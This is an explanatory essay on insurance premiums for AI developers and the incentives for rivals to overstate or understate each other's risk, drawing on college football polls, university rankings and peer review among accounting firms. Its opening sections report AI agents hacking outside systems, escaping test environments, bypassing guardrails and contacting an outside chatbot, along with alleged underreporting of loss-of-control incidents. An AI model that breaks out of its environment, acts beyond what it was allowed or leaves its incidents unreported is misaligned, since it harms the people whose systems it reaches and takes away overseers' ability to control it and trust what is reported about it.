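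California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models also accessed private data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One hacked site contained health information. The breach was public by the autumn, when Florida's attorney general cited it in a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

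In May, a month before the alleged access to the Australian sites, a rival could not have reported it because it had not happened yet. Even a month afterwards, the rival would have needed a source inside OpenAI or the Australian government. A developer that wanted to warn about such break-ins could only have argued that they were likely in general, as with the July attack.

The difficulty applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's testing. Anthropic disclosed this at the end of July, after the Hugging Face attack had become news. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the faulty tests went back to April.

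In late June, OpenAI could have learned of these breaches only through a leak, a shared contractor or one of the victims. Its best evidence about Anthropic would have been its own agents' misbehaviour, since both companies were running similar tests without the usual safeguards. But OpenAI had not yet understood what its agents were doing.

### Twenty-seven incidents or more than eighty?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. NPR reported that outside researchers had also found fewer incidents than OpenAI disclosed to investigators. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the state.

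The larger count refers to times that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. Bonta's office also describes "at least 80 cyber incidents", which sounds more like 80 attacks on other people's computers, but the complaint does not establish that. Still, an insurer that set premiums in proportion to known incidents would have charged about a third as much using the public count of 27, and a rival relying on the same public information would also have undercounted the incidents.

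The missing incidents may not have been minor. In an incident that OpenAI did disclose, on 20 September, an agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. The delay is stronger evidence about the company's controls than the escape alone, but an incident count would omit the delay.

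Incident counts depend on how thoroughly a company searches and what it decides to count. In a lawsuit, Florida's attorney general alleged that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating tens of thousands of instances in which their products had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or done something similar. A developer that searches its records thoroughly might report 80 incidents while a careless one reports five, so charging companies per incident would penalize the more thorough one.

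OpenAI says California has singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious stake in this informal claim about its rivals, but the claim is partly right, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems. However, OpenAI offered no evidence that rivals lose control of agents as often as it does, and it probably has no way of knowing.

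California obtained its figure because it can investigate a company and subpoena documents, and competitors have no subpoena power. Even so, The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages.

### How developers guard this information

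In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon said much the same. As of 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publications, two people told Reuters. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

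Some of this caution comes from the companies' fear that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. But the information a developer most wants to protect can be what someone needs to judge how dangerous its models are. For example, a training method might explain both why a model performs well and why it deceives its users. Any rule that keeps the method from competitors also makes it harder for the public to check an assessment of the model's risk.

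METR got the most generous terms at Anthropic, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed. Evaluators must also be independent of the company, for example by not holding its shares, according to Punto Informatico.

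Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR has the highest level, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

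OpenAI's arrangements vary by assessor. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research can see records of misbehaviour and of how OpenAI intervened, ITPro reported. A competitor would need these records for a useful cross-report. METR now works with both companies, so any rule against working at two developers at once would have to apply to individual employees rather than the whole organisation.

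Even after a developer agrees to give access, it can be slow to arrive. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their report on the July attack, but needed six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, Reuters reported. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, so even an assessor with no competing product can have a reason to avoid being harsh.

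Employees who talk to assessors may also feel at risk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, other employees would be unlikely to risk telling a competitor more.

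### Whether a rival's view adds anything

Suppose Google tells an insurer that Meta's internal monitoring is weak. If Google learned this from public sources, the insurer can read them too. If Google knows something that isn't public, it probably got the information from Meta itself, from someone who has worked at or with Meta, or by spying.

Each way a developer could learn about a rival's internal practices has a problem. If Meta voluntarily told Google about its practices, an insurer could require Meta to supply the same information as a condition of cover. Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements restrict what former employees can reveal. Espionage is illegal, and a company could hardly cite it as evidence. Gossip between friends at different companies is probably common and might help an inspector decide where to look, but it is a poor basis for a bill of several hundred million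 dollars.

Cross-reports that only repeat public information can mislead an insurer that counts them as new evidence. Suppose the insurer thinks a disaster has a 1% chance, and a published report then doubles the odds, which raises the probability to about 2%. If three rivals read the same report and each tells the insurer that the odds have doubled, and it treats all four reports as independent evidence, it would double the odds four times and arrive at about 14%. Averaging the four reports would avoid this error, but the rivals' reports would then add nothing.

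Rivals could still contribute by understanding public information better than an insurer does. For example, an engineer who runs a monitoring system may notice that a reassuring sentence in a competitor's report leaves out the traffic most likely to cause trouble. Rivals have less of an advantage over METR, whose staff have also seen inside several companies and do not sell a competing model. An insurer could also hire people with the same expertise.

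The better argument for asking developers about their rivals' risk is that they know what has happened at their own companies. If a company has lost control of its own agents 80 times, it has learned something about how hard agents are to contain, even if it has no inside information about its competitors. Its estimate of their risk can reflect that experience without describing any incidents. Trout's survey could collect this kind of information, particularly if the company's answer affects only other developers' premiums.

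A company would mostly learn about the technology from its own accidents. It might learn that agents at this level of ability often escape, which would justify a higher premium for every developer that trains them, but it would not learn whether Meta contains its agents better than Google does. The experience is also useful only if the company has recognised it. In early July, OpenAI had the most alarming evidence in the industry without knowing what it meant.

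## When does a developer gain by overstating a rival's risk?

If an insurer sets premiums by averaging developers' estimates of each other's risk, a developer that knows little about its rivals can still raise their premiums, because its guess counts as much as a well-founded estimate. Whether it has a reason to exaggerate depends on what it gains when a rival suffers. It might win sales from a rival that has to pay more. It might also gain if an official inspects the rival or halts its training, or if worried customers leave. Some developers also have safety policies that reduce their own obligations when competitors look dangerous.

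### How a rival's costs turn into profit

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a firm can profit by making a rival's business more expensive, even if it does nothing to improve its own. A rival whose costs go up tends to produce less and charge more. Some of its customers go to its competitors, who can then sell more or raise their own prices.

The older way to hurt a rival is to sell at a loss, which costs the aggressor money from the first day and pays off only if the rival leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman (1987) argued that raising a rival's costs is more credible because it can be profitable even if the rival stays in business. One strategy they modelled was buying more of an input than the firm needs, so that everyone else pays more for it. An AI developer could try this with chips, at enormous expense, whereas overstating a rival's risk in a survey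 costs almost nothing.

A developer doesn't automatically gain by overstating a rival's risk, though. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed judging claims that a firm raised its rivals' costs by whether the rivals' cost disadvantage is large enough for the accused firm to raise its own price. Suppose Google overstates Meta's risk and Meta has to charge more. Google can raise its prices only if OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't pick up Meta's customers at the old price. Otherwise, Google would take all the risk of being caught, and its other competitors would share the benefit.

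Firms can also gain from a cost that everyone pays, as long as their rivals pay more of it. One of the earliest examples in this literature is Oliver Williamson's 1968 analysis of wage bargaining. Hviid and Olczak recount in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that a case against a US mining firm prompted the analysis. A higher wage across an industry does the most damage to the companies that use the most labour.

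Trout's survey names no company, but a developer could still single out rivals by the size of their training runs. One that trains smaller models could answer honestly about runs like its own and exaggerate the danger of the largest runs, which only the market leaders attempt.

### A yearly fee or a fee per training run

Most of the theory concerns variable costs, which grow with the amount a firm produces. A premium could be a variable cost or a lump sum, and the difference matters a lot to a rival deciding whether to exaggerate the risk.

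Suppose a developer is considering a training run that would cost $1 billion and bring in $1.3 billion. If rivals' exaggerated risk reports add $500 million to the fee for that run, it would lose $200 million. The developer would probably cancel it, leaving its competitors with one less new model to face. But if the $500 million is added to a yearly fee that the developer owes whether or not it trains anything, the run still earns $300 million, so a sensible developer goes ahead. The higher fee makes the developer poorer, but its competitors still face the new model.

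A lump sum can still hurt a company that is short of cash or close to leaving the market, and it can keep out a newcomer. For the large developers, it should affect competition much less than a fee of the same size on each run. Trout's per-run fee gives developers a reason to consider the danger of each run, but it also lets their rivals gain more by exaggerating that danger.

Once a developer has trained a model and paid the fee for that training run, the fee doesn't add to the cost of serving another customer, so it gives the developer no direct reason to charge customers more. Rivals would gain mostly from models that the developer delays, shrinks or never trains.

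### Five developers and an average

Suppose five developers each have $100 billion of insurance cover, and everyone believes that each has a 1% chance a year of causing a loss that uses all of it. The insurer averages the other four developers' estimates of each developer's risk and charges the expected loss as the premium. If everyone reports honestly, each pays $1 billion a year. Suppose also that a developer gains 10 cents for every extra dollar a rival pays in premiums, because it wins some of the rival's business.

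Developer A now reports that B has a 3% risk. The average for B rises to 1.5%, which adds $500 million to B's premium and earns A $50 million. If A does this to all four rivals, it earns $200 million. Its own premium doesn't change, because the insurer never uses A's estimate of its own risk.

The others can do the same. If all five report 3% for everyone else, each pays $3 billion, which is $2 billion more than before. Each recovers 10 cents for every extra dollar its four rivals pay, or $800 million, and ends up $1.2 billion worse off.

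Knowing this doesn't help A much. If the other four exaggerate, A ends up $1.4 billion worse off by staying honest and $1.2 billion worse off by exaggerating too. A gains $200 million by exaggerating whatever the others do, which is what Trout meant by a prisoner's dilemma.

Adding 16 independent experts who all estimate 1% to each average greatly weakens the motive to overstate, because A's estimate for B is then one of 20 instead of one of four.

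| What the developers report | Premium of each target, rivals only | Effect on A | Premium of each target, with 16 experts | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports 1% | $1.0 billion | None | $1.0 billion | None |
| A reports 3% for B | $1.5 billion | Gains $50 million | $1.1 billion | Gains $10 million |
| A reports 3% for all four | $1.5 billion | Gains $200 million | $1.1 billion | Gains $40 million |
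| All five report 3% for each other | $3.0 billion | Loses $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion | Loses $240 million |

Including the experts in the average reduces the effect of a given lie, but A can tell a bigger one. If A reported 11% for B instead of 3%, it would again add $500 million to B's premium. An 11% answer among nineteen answers of 1% would look odd, so the protection against such a lie depends on someone noticing it and being willing to act.

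The 10 cents is the most important number here, and nobody has measured it for AI companies. With a lump-sum premium it might be close to zero, and then even a small cost of lying would outweigh the gain. If it were above 25 cents, all five developers would gain when they all exaggerated, since each would get back more than a dollar from its four rivals' higher premiums for every extra dollar it paid. That money would come from customers, through higher prices. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, regulation that raises costs can benefit even the firms it puts at a disadvantage, so this is possible, but the developers would have to pass on most of the premium.

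Trout recommends that the government spend the fees on safety research, which could add to the motive to overstate. Developers would propose projects and help fund them, and the government would top up their contributions, adding more for projects with more contributors. A rival's higher premium would therefore help pay for research that might lower the reporter's own fees. But every developer would benefit from that research no matter who exaggerated, so this is probably a minor consideration.

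### Inspections, pauses and lost customers

When a cross-report could prompt an inspection or a pause, an official either acts or doesn't, rather than averaging it with other reports. An exaggeration therefore achieves nothing unless it changes the official's decision, but if it does, it can harm the rival far more than a change in its premium would.

Pauses and extra safeguards can be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks a kind of training it uses to prepare models for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Its new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI chose these measures itself. But if a regulator imposed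 them on a company because a competitor had warned about that company, the competitor would benefit, and the monitoring cost would be the variable kind that Salop and Scheffman had in mind.

A developer gains more from exaggerating a rival's risk when regulators trust what rivals tell them. Suppose a pause would cost a rival $40 million a day in sales for two weeks, and a fifth of those sales would move to the developer that gave the warning. That developer would gain $112 million in sales. If its exaggerated warning raises the chance of a pause by only five percentage points, the warning is worth $5.6 million in expected sales, which might not be worth the trouble. If regulators rely heavily on the warning and it raises the chance by 50 points, it is worth $56 million.

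Developers believe that a pause helps their competitors. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that pausing was a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic makes a similar argument about pausing alone. Both have a reason to stress the disadvantage, since it supports their calls for rules that bind everyone. Still, a company that expects to lose ground during its own pause presumably expects to gain ground when a rival pauses.

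The last commercial way to gain is by winning the rival's customers. If a developer publishes a frightening test result about a rival, some customers will leave, but they won't necessarily go to that developer. If its product is one of four alternatives they like equally, about a quarter would choose it. A hospital that stops using one company's model might also wait before using anyone's. A developer would therefore gain most from a public alarm when its own product is the obvious substitute.

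### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI has promised to put certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches a "High" level of ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and stricter ones at the "Critical" level. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to relax those requirements in response to a competitor's actions.

The relevant clause applies when a competitor releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

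These conditions are fairly demanding, and an exaggerated number in a survey wouldn't satisfy them. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The last condition also ties OpenAI's minimum level of protection to the competitor's, so the more careless the competitor appears, the less protection OpenAI has to maintain.

Before a release, an internal group of OpenAI leaders also takes rivals into account when judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. One factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments", based on other companies' models and any public evidence about their safeguards. If another company's model already makes the world look dangerous, one more model seems to add less danger. OpenAI doesn't list a public admission among the conditions for this judgement.

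The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin linked the rewrite to a new model, Astra, approaching the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify Astra as Critical.

Anthropic has gone further in making its commitments depend on other developers. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

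| What Anthropic has to believe about its rivals | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
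| It has "strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at comparable cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

Each promise gets weaker as Anthropic's opinion of its rivals gets worse. The first no longer applies if a competitor is close to building a highly capable model. The second applies only if every competitor has a good safety argument. The third never applies to a rival whose measures are no better than Anthropic's.

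OpenAI needs evidence that a competitor is dangerous before it can relax its own requirements, whereas Anthropic's promises apply only if it has evidence that its competitors are far behind or careful. If Anthropic is unsure about them, its promises don't bind it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

Anthropic would therefore have less reason than OpenAI to overstate a rival's risk for the sake of its own policy, because it would only need to avoid concluding that the rival was safe. It could do that sincerely, since people find it easy to doubt a competitor's good practices. A company that has convinced itself its rivals are riskier than they are isn't lying, but it would give an insurer the same inflated number as a company that was.

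Anthropic gives a serious reason for this arrangement. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it didn't make sense to commit unilaterally if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this collective action problem as the company's main justification for the February 2026 rewrite, which replaced an earlier commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

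That earlier commitment was less firm than it looked. In a forum post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the rewrite pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the commitment was firmer.

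Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations that the appendix doesn't cover. As of July 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while reckless ones go ahead, had "not yet arisen". A company looking for an excuse to relax would probably have described its rivals more harshly.

One of Anthropic's recommendations to the industry gives developers a motive to understate a rival's risk. Anthropic recommends that companies protect the files that make up their most capable models against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Companies bound by such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats, so a developer could save money on security by vouching for its rivals.

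### What makes exaggeration expensive

Alarm about one company may make insurers and the public worry about others. Free Press Journal described how the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models brought all the leading developers under more scrutiny. Those incidents were real, but alarm about an invented danger could spread in the same way. An insurer told that B's agents are likely to escape will wonder about A's agents too.

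In the five-developer example, suppose A's report about B leads the insurer to raise B's premium by $500 million and everyone else's by a quarter of that, or $125 million each. A recovers 10% of the extra premiums its four rivals pay, which is about $88 million, so it loses about $38 million overall. A breaks even if about 14% of B's increase is added to each other developer's premium, and loses money if the share is higher.

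This makes some claims much safer to exaggerate than others. "Agents that can hack are dangerous" would apply to A as well, while "B doesn't monitor its agents" would apply only to B, at least if A can show that it monitors its own. A developer that wanted to hurt a rival would choose a fault particular to that rival, which is also the kind outsiders find hardest to check.

Rivals can also retaliate. A gains $50 million by exaggerating B's risk, but if B does the same to A next year, A's premium goes up by $500 million. A 10% chance of that would cancel the gain. If A exaggerates about everyone, the other four companies can guess that A is responsible even when assessments are averaged, because their premiums go up while A's stays the same. The threat deters A only if B would otherwise have been honest, and it matters most among companies that expect to deal with each other year after year.

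Exaggerating should also hurt a developer's credibility, though how much depends on what it said. A false test result would damage its reputation with regulators and customers once somebody repeated the test. Inflating a probability is much safer. If one developer says 3% and everyone else says 1%, the insurer may suspect a lie, but a developer with real private information would also give an unusual answer, and an insurer that ignores unusual answers loses the information it wanted.

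If a developer becomes known for exaggerating its rivals' risks, the insurer may give its future reports less weight. For a dishonest developer, this mostly means losing future chances to profit from exaggeration. It matters more to a developer that expects to see a real danger at a rival one day and to need officials to believe its report.

Developers could also share losses. Nuclear operators in the United States have to contribute after a serious accident at any plant if the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. If AI developers did this, a $100 billion disaster at one of the five could cost each of them $20 billion. A developer whose exaggerated report sent inspectors to the wrong company might then have to help pay for an accident at the company that nobody inspected.

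Whether a common pool discourages or encourages overstatement depends on how it divides its bill. If the five developers split the total equally, A's exaggeration about B adds $100 million to everyone's premium. A gets back $40 million from its four rivals' higher costs and loses $60 million overall, so it has no reason to exaggerate. But with equal shares, nobody pays less for being careful. If the pool instead needs a fixed $5 billion and divides it according to assessed risk, A's report raises B's share and lowers everyone else's. A's own premium falls by about $91 million, which is more than it earned in the original example.

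### How competitors score each other in practice

Nobody has published data on AI developers reporting rivals' risk under such a scheme, but researchers have studied competitors who grade each other in other fields. Some of the best evidence comes from American college football. According to Yale Daily News, about 60 coaches voted each week to rank the country's top 25 teams, and their poll was one of three rankings that determined which teams reached the most lucrative end-of-season games.

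Kotchen and Potoski (2014), in *Conflicts of interest distort public evaluations*, compared individual college football coaches' ballots from 2005 to 2010 with computer rankings, which were free of conflicts of interest. Coaches placed their own teams more than two positions too high on average, and teams from their own conference almost one position too high, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Study Shows NCAA Football Coaches are Biased in Weekly Rankings* (2011). They also favoured teams they had beaten, which made their own record look better. Money seems to have mattered too. Conferences typically share the revenue from the big games, and an extra payoff of $3.3 million to $5 million was associated with a ranking about one position higher.

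Each of these coaches had very little influence, since moving a team up two places on one of 60 ballots changes its average by a thirtieth of a place. They still moved teams up, so adding independent experts to a panel may make a developer's exaggeration less harmful without making it less common.

The coaches mostly overrated their own teams, and sometimes overrated an opponent when that served their interests. Both biases differ from overstating a rival's risk, and a rule that ignores a developer's estimate of its own risk would prevent the first. The study also needed an unbiased benchmark, which football has in computer rankings based on hundreds of games. An insurer has nothing comparable for disasters that haven't happened, so it would struggle to detect a bias of the same size.

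College rankings offer a closer parallel to what AI developers might do. *U.S. News & World Report* asks presidents and other senior staff to rate other colleges from 1 to 5, and in 2009 these ratings made up a quarter of a university's score in its main ranking. That year Catherine Watt, an official at Clemson University in South Carolina, told a conference that Clemson's leaders rated all other universities' programmes below average. Clemson rejected the accusation. This is one insider's account of one university, so it proves little about how common the practice is. But it shows how easily someone can mark down rivals in a survey that asks for an opinion and no evidence, as Trout's does.

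Experiments can isolate the effect of the prize. The economists Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm paid students to prepare letters for mailing and, in some sessions, added a bonus for the most productive student. In some versions the students assessed each other's output, and an independent person also checked it. The students were more likely to sabotage each other's scores when a bonus was available. The bonus made them work harder when sabotage was impossible, but when it was possible they did less, apparently because they expected their rivals to mark them down.

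The fall in effort may be the most worrying result for an insurer. In the five-developer example, suppose every rival reports 3% whatever a developer does. A developer that halves its true risk from 1% to 0.5% saves nothing, though honest reports would have cut its premium by $500 million. With the 16 experts in the average, it would save $400 million even if all its rivals ignored the improvement. Students stuffing envelopes for an hour's pay differ from companies with safety teams, lawyers and reputations to protect, but the mechanism only requires people to expect that good work won't improve their score, whatever the size of the prize.

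Stefano Balietti, Robert Goldstone and Dirk Helbing ran a laboratory game in which participants created images, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed each other's submissions. When the rewards were more competitive, reviewers were less fair, agreed with each other less and rejected more work. The researchers then collected 23,627 ratings of the images from people online and found that the stricter selection hadn't raised the average quality of the accepted images, because reviewers were also rejecting more of the good ones. Competition did have a benefit, since it led participants to produce more varied work.

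This result applies best to cross-reports that rest on opinion. Judging a picture is largely a matter of taste, so a reviewer can be unfair without anyone being able to prove it. The same is true of a developer that estimates a rival's chance of causing a disaster at 3%. The result applies less well to tests that someone else can repeat. An insurer also shouldn't assume that harsh assessments err on the side of caution. If developers overstate the risk of careful and careless rivals alike, everyone's premium rises and the insurer still can't tell which company is more dangerous.

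## When do rivals gain by vouching for each other?

When one developer exaggerates a rival's risk, it gains at the rival's expense. But developers could also gain together by understating each other's risk, because premiums are money that leaves the industry. Suppose the same five developers, each with $100 billion of cover, all report 0% for each other although they believe the risk is 1%. Each saves its $1 billion premium. Its four rivals also save $1 billion each, which costs it $400 million if it loses 10 cents of business for every dollar a rival saves. Each developer is then $600 million better off than if all five had been honest.

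The insurer collects nothing and still owes up to $100 billion after a disaster. If the insurer is a government, taxpayers carry that risk for free. The premium also no longer gives developers a reason to be careful, because reckless ones pay nothing too.

### Why one survey isn't enough

A developer does even better if it breaks this bargain while the others keep it. If A reports 3% for each of its four rivals while they all report 0%, each rival's average is 0.75% and its premium is $750 million. A earns $300 million from their higher costs and still pays no premium.

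| What the developers report | Effect on A, compared with honest reports from everyone |
|---|---|
| All five report 0% | Gains $600 million |
| A reports 3%, the others report 0% | Gains $900 million |
| A reports 0%, the others report 3% | Loses $1.5 billion |
| All five report 3% | Loses $1.2 billion |

Whether the others report 0% or 3%, A is $300 million better off reporting 3%. If the survey happened only once, each developer would have a reason to break its promise, and each would know that the others had the same reason.

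### When the survey comes back every year

Trout's survey would be repeated, perhaps every year, which gives the developers a way to punish each other. For example, they could all report 0% until anyone reports more, then all report 3% every year after that.

A developer that cheats gains an extra $300 million this year, but in every later year it loses $1.2 billion instead of gaining $600 million, a difference of $1.8 billion. If the developer values a dollar arriving next year at d dollars today, it values a dollar in two years at d × d, and so on. The future losses together are then worth $1.8 billion × d ÷ (1 − d) today. Cheating doesn't pay if this is at least $300 million, which is true when d is at least 300 ÷ 2,100, or one seventh.

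This condition is very easy to meet. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would keep to the bargain even if it thought the scheme had only a one-in-six chance of lasting another year. A temporary punishment would also work. If the developers reported 3% for one year and then forgave each other, the threshold would be one sixth instead of one seventh.

The calculation depends on several assumptions.

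- Every developer finds out after each survey whether anyone cheated.
- Nobody knows which survey will be the last. If they did, each would cheat in the last one, which would leave nothing to protect in the one before, and the bargain would unravel back to the start.
- The same five developers take part every year, and each recovers the same 10 cents from a rival's extra dollar.
- The insurer charges whatever the average implies, even when five competitors all declare each other harmless.
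- Nobody gets fined.

The last two are the least realistic. An insurer would notice a row of zeros, but the developers could report 0.5% instead, which would look like sincere optimism and still earn each of them $300 million a year. The condition would still be one seventh, because a smaller discount shrinks the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment by the same proportion. For the same reason, the exaggerated figure could be 3% or 10% without changing the condition, as long as cheats and punishers use the same one.

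Whether developers gain by vouching for each other depends on how fiercely they compete. If a developer gains g dollars for each extra dollar a rival pays, the condition becomes d ≥ g ÷ (1 − 3g). So d must be at least 1/17 when g is 5 cents, and at least 1/2 when g is 20 cents. At 25 cents, the developers gain nothing from leniency, because each loses as much from its rivals' savings as it makes from its own. Above 25 cents, they would do better if they all exaggerated each other's risk, as the last section showed. An insurer would therefore want to estimate g before predicting whether developers will understate or overstate each other's risk.

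Meeting the condition means only that reciprocal leniency could last once it had started. Five developers that all report 3% every year are also in a stable position, since none of them gains by being the only one to change its number. To reach the lenient outcome, they would have to settle on a low number together, which is much easier if they talk.

### What helps leniency and what breaks it

Having few competitors helps rivals keep vouching for each other, because five companies can work out who cheated far more easily than thirty can, even if the insurer keeps every report secret. The usual reason that price cartels work better with few members doesn't apply to a survey. Adding members to a cartel makes cheating more tempting, because each member's share of the profit shrinks while the market that a cheat could capture stays the same size. In a survey, a lone high answer counts for less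 as more answers are averaged.

Adding 16 independent experts who all report 1% cuts the gain from leniency from $600 million a year to $120 million. A still has to value next year's dollar at only one seventh of today's to stay lenient, because the experts dilute the gain from cheating and the cost of punishment equally. But they make cheating harder to spot. A's 3% would now add $150 million to each rival's premium, and so would a rise of less than 0.2 percentage points in the experts' average, which could easily happen after an accident in the news. If the others had only a 10% chance of noticing each time A cheated, A would have to value next year's dollar at about 63 cents to stay lenient. With a 1% chance, it would have to be 94 cents. This is a good argument for sealing individual reports, at least when the panel is large enough that rivals can't easily infer one member's report from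 their premiums.

Shared ownership pushes developers to assess each other's risk more leniently. Suppose A owned 15% of B. An extra dollar on B's premium would earn A 10 cents in sales but cost it 15 cents through its shares, so A would prefer to keep B's premium low even without a bargain. Google, for example, is one of Anthropic's investors. The football coaches who favoured teams from their own conference are probably the closest example in the data to competitors with a common owner.

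Developers may also understate a rival's risk to avoid alarming insurers or regulators. Even a true report can hurt A, as an exaggerated one can, by making the insurer worry about every developer. If honestly reporting 1% would raise everyone's premium, including A's, A is better off reporting 0%, even in a single survey. The same applies if a report might lead to new rules for the whole industry.

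A new competitor can disrupt the arrangement. Suppose a sixth developer joins and honestly reports 1% for the other five, who still report 0% for each other. Each of the five now pays $200 million. They could invite the newcomer to join the arrangement, or they could all report 3% for it, which would make it owe $3 billion for the same risk. Incumbents might well prefer to understate each other's risk and overstate any newcomer's, and an insurer that looked only for a suspiciously low average could miss this.

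Two developers can also make a private deal. If A and B report 0% for each other and are otherwise honest, each saves $250 million on its premium and loses $25 million to the other. The other three developers have done nothing wrong and might not notice the deal.

Whistleblowers are probably the cheapest way to break up a deal, and the modest rewards that Trout suggests would be enough in this example. Each company gains $600 million a year, and several people at each of the five companies would have to know about the deal. A $5 million reward is less than 1% of one company's yearly gain, but it would tempt most employees. Fines have to be much bigger than rewards. Even a $3 billion fine, three times the premium a developer avoided, would deter it only if it thought its chance of getting caught was above one in five.

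A reward for reporting secret agreements only works if employees have one to report, though. They don't if each developer just notices that the others gave it a low risk score last year and gives them low scores in return.

### What happened when accountants reviewed each other

American accounting firms were in roughly this position for years. After a series of scandals in the 1970s, the profession regulated itself through its trade body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every three years, a firm that audited companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to let other accountants review its quality controls. The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers. They then published a clean opinion, an unmodified opinion that listed significant weaknesses, or, for serious faults, a modified or adverse opinion (Hilary and Lennox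 2005, *The credibility of self-regulation*).

A firm could choose which competitor reviewed it. The institute prohibited reciprocal reviews, so if Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, Andersen couldn't review Deloitte. Hilary and Lennox found no reciprocal reviews in their sample. But the ban applied only to direct swaps, so five large firms could still form a circle in which each reviewed the next. A firm that went easy on the one it reviewed could hope that its own reviewer would do the same.

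In 2002 the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the system in which US accounting firms reviewed each other, acknowledged that many people saw it as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours".

In one embarrassing case, Deloitte vouched for its rival Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. Weeks later, Andersen announced that Deloitte had examined 240 of its audits and found "reasonable assurance" that its controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte had also done Andersen's previous review, in 1998, and hadn't reported any problems then either.

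*Andersen audits slated by DTT* (Accountancy Age, 2002) reports that Deloitte criticised how Andersen documented some procedures and communicated with clients' audit committees, and found shortcomings in the letters Andersen obtained from management. Deloitte still gave Andersen a clean review overall, even though the oversight board had sent three or four of its own auditors to monitor the work.

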